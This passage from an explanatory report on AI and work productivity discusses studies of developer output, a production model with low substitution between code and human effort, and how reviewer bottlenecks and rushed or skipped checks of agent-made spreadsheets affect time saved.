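The gap between code and finished work is even wider among individual developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 of them. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents increased the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and the number of software releases by only 30%.

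Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort that has to follow it. If code X and human effort E had equal weight, the output of one stage would be

(0.5X⁻³ + 0.5E⁻³)^(−1/3).

With effort unchanged, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

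Review accounts for only part of the missing output. Launching a product also takes human work, and developers may put more into each release, which a count of releases would miss. People also have to want the result. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four marketplaces but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

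The GitHub effects are much larger than those at the Jellyfish firms, partly because the GitHub study covers people who had adopted the tools, while a firm that adopts agents also employs people who don't use them. The two studies complement each other because the GitHub data leave out most software that firms write for their own use. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers expect AI to relieve some of the human bottlenecks as it improves.

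### What a full queue does to the invoice task

A reviewer who falls behind can let checks take longer or rush them. The table shows both for an agent that gets 80% of spreadsheets right. For the longer check, it adds the 58.5% from Chen and Stratton's study and counts all the extra time as working time, which is probably too pessimistic. The rushed check takes half the usual time and, on the search curve used earlier, catches 45% of wrong spreadsheets instead of 70%.

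| Reviewer's response | Length of check | Average time per spreadsheet | Compared with 4 hours by hand | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No queue | 45 minutes | 3.96 hours | Saves 2 minutes | 80% |
| Longer check | 71 minutes | 4.40 hours | Loses 24 minutes | 83% |
| Hurried check | 22.5 minutes | 5.37 hours | Loses 1.4 hours | 86% |
| Approval without reading | None | 8.25 hours | Loses 4.25 hours | 91% |

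Hurrying reviews does more than three times as much damage as slowing them down, although the shorter review times would look like an improvement. A firm that rewards reviewers for clearing the queue is therefore likely to get the worse result.

Suppose instead that the reviewer has time to check only half of the spreadsheets properly. With the 80% agent, the firm should delegate that half and do the rest by hand, for an average of 3.98 hours. Checking half and passing on the others unread would average 6.1 hours. With an agent that is right 90% of the time, hurried checks on everything become the best choice because there are fewer errors to miss. They average 3.0 hours, against 3.24 for doing half by hand.

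When reviewers' time is the limit, the firm should also choose tasks by hours saved per hour of review. With the 90% agent, an invoice spreadsheet saves 1.52 hours and takes 0.75 hours to review, or about 2 hours saved per hour of review. A task that saves only 1 hour but takes 15 minutes to review saves 4 hours per hour of review, so it should come first.

### Offices without formal review

Most offices have nothing like a pull request, where someone usually has to approve a programmer's code before its release. A manager can send out an unchecked spreadsheet, and a colleague can use the total without checking it either. Evidence from software may therefore understate the danger elsewhere. The extra work wouldn't cause a measurable delay, but would show up later as accepted errors or as time that recipients spend on other people's poor output.

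Delegation is spreading quickly in such offices. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much AI text in June 2026 as in November 2025. Much of that text may be intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but if lawyers needed to read even a quarter of the increase, they would have four times as much AI text to read as before.

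One trial suggests that a bottleneck can arise before formal review begins. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes how the company assigned free use of Claude Code at random to 400 social scientists. After six months, they had begun 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Journal reviewers can't have caused this, since they see papers only after submission. Six months is short for a research project, so the papers may still come. But the researchers with free use were also more likely to use AI for robustness checks (39% against 28%), and they still had to interpret the results and write them up.

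An office can estimate whether its checking is keeping up even without a visible queue. If the departments produce 60 spreadsheets a week, which would take 45 hours to check properly, and the people responsible have only 30 hours, they must be skipping at least a third of that work.
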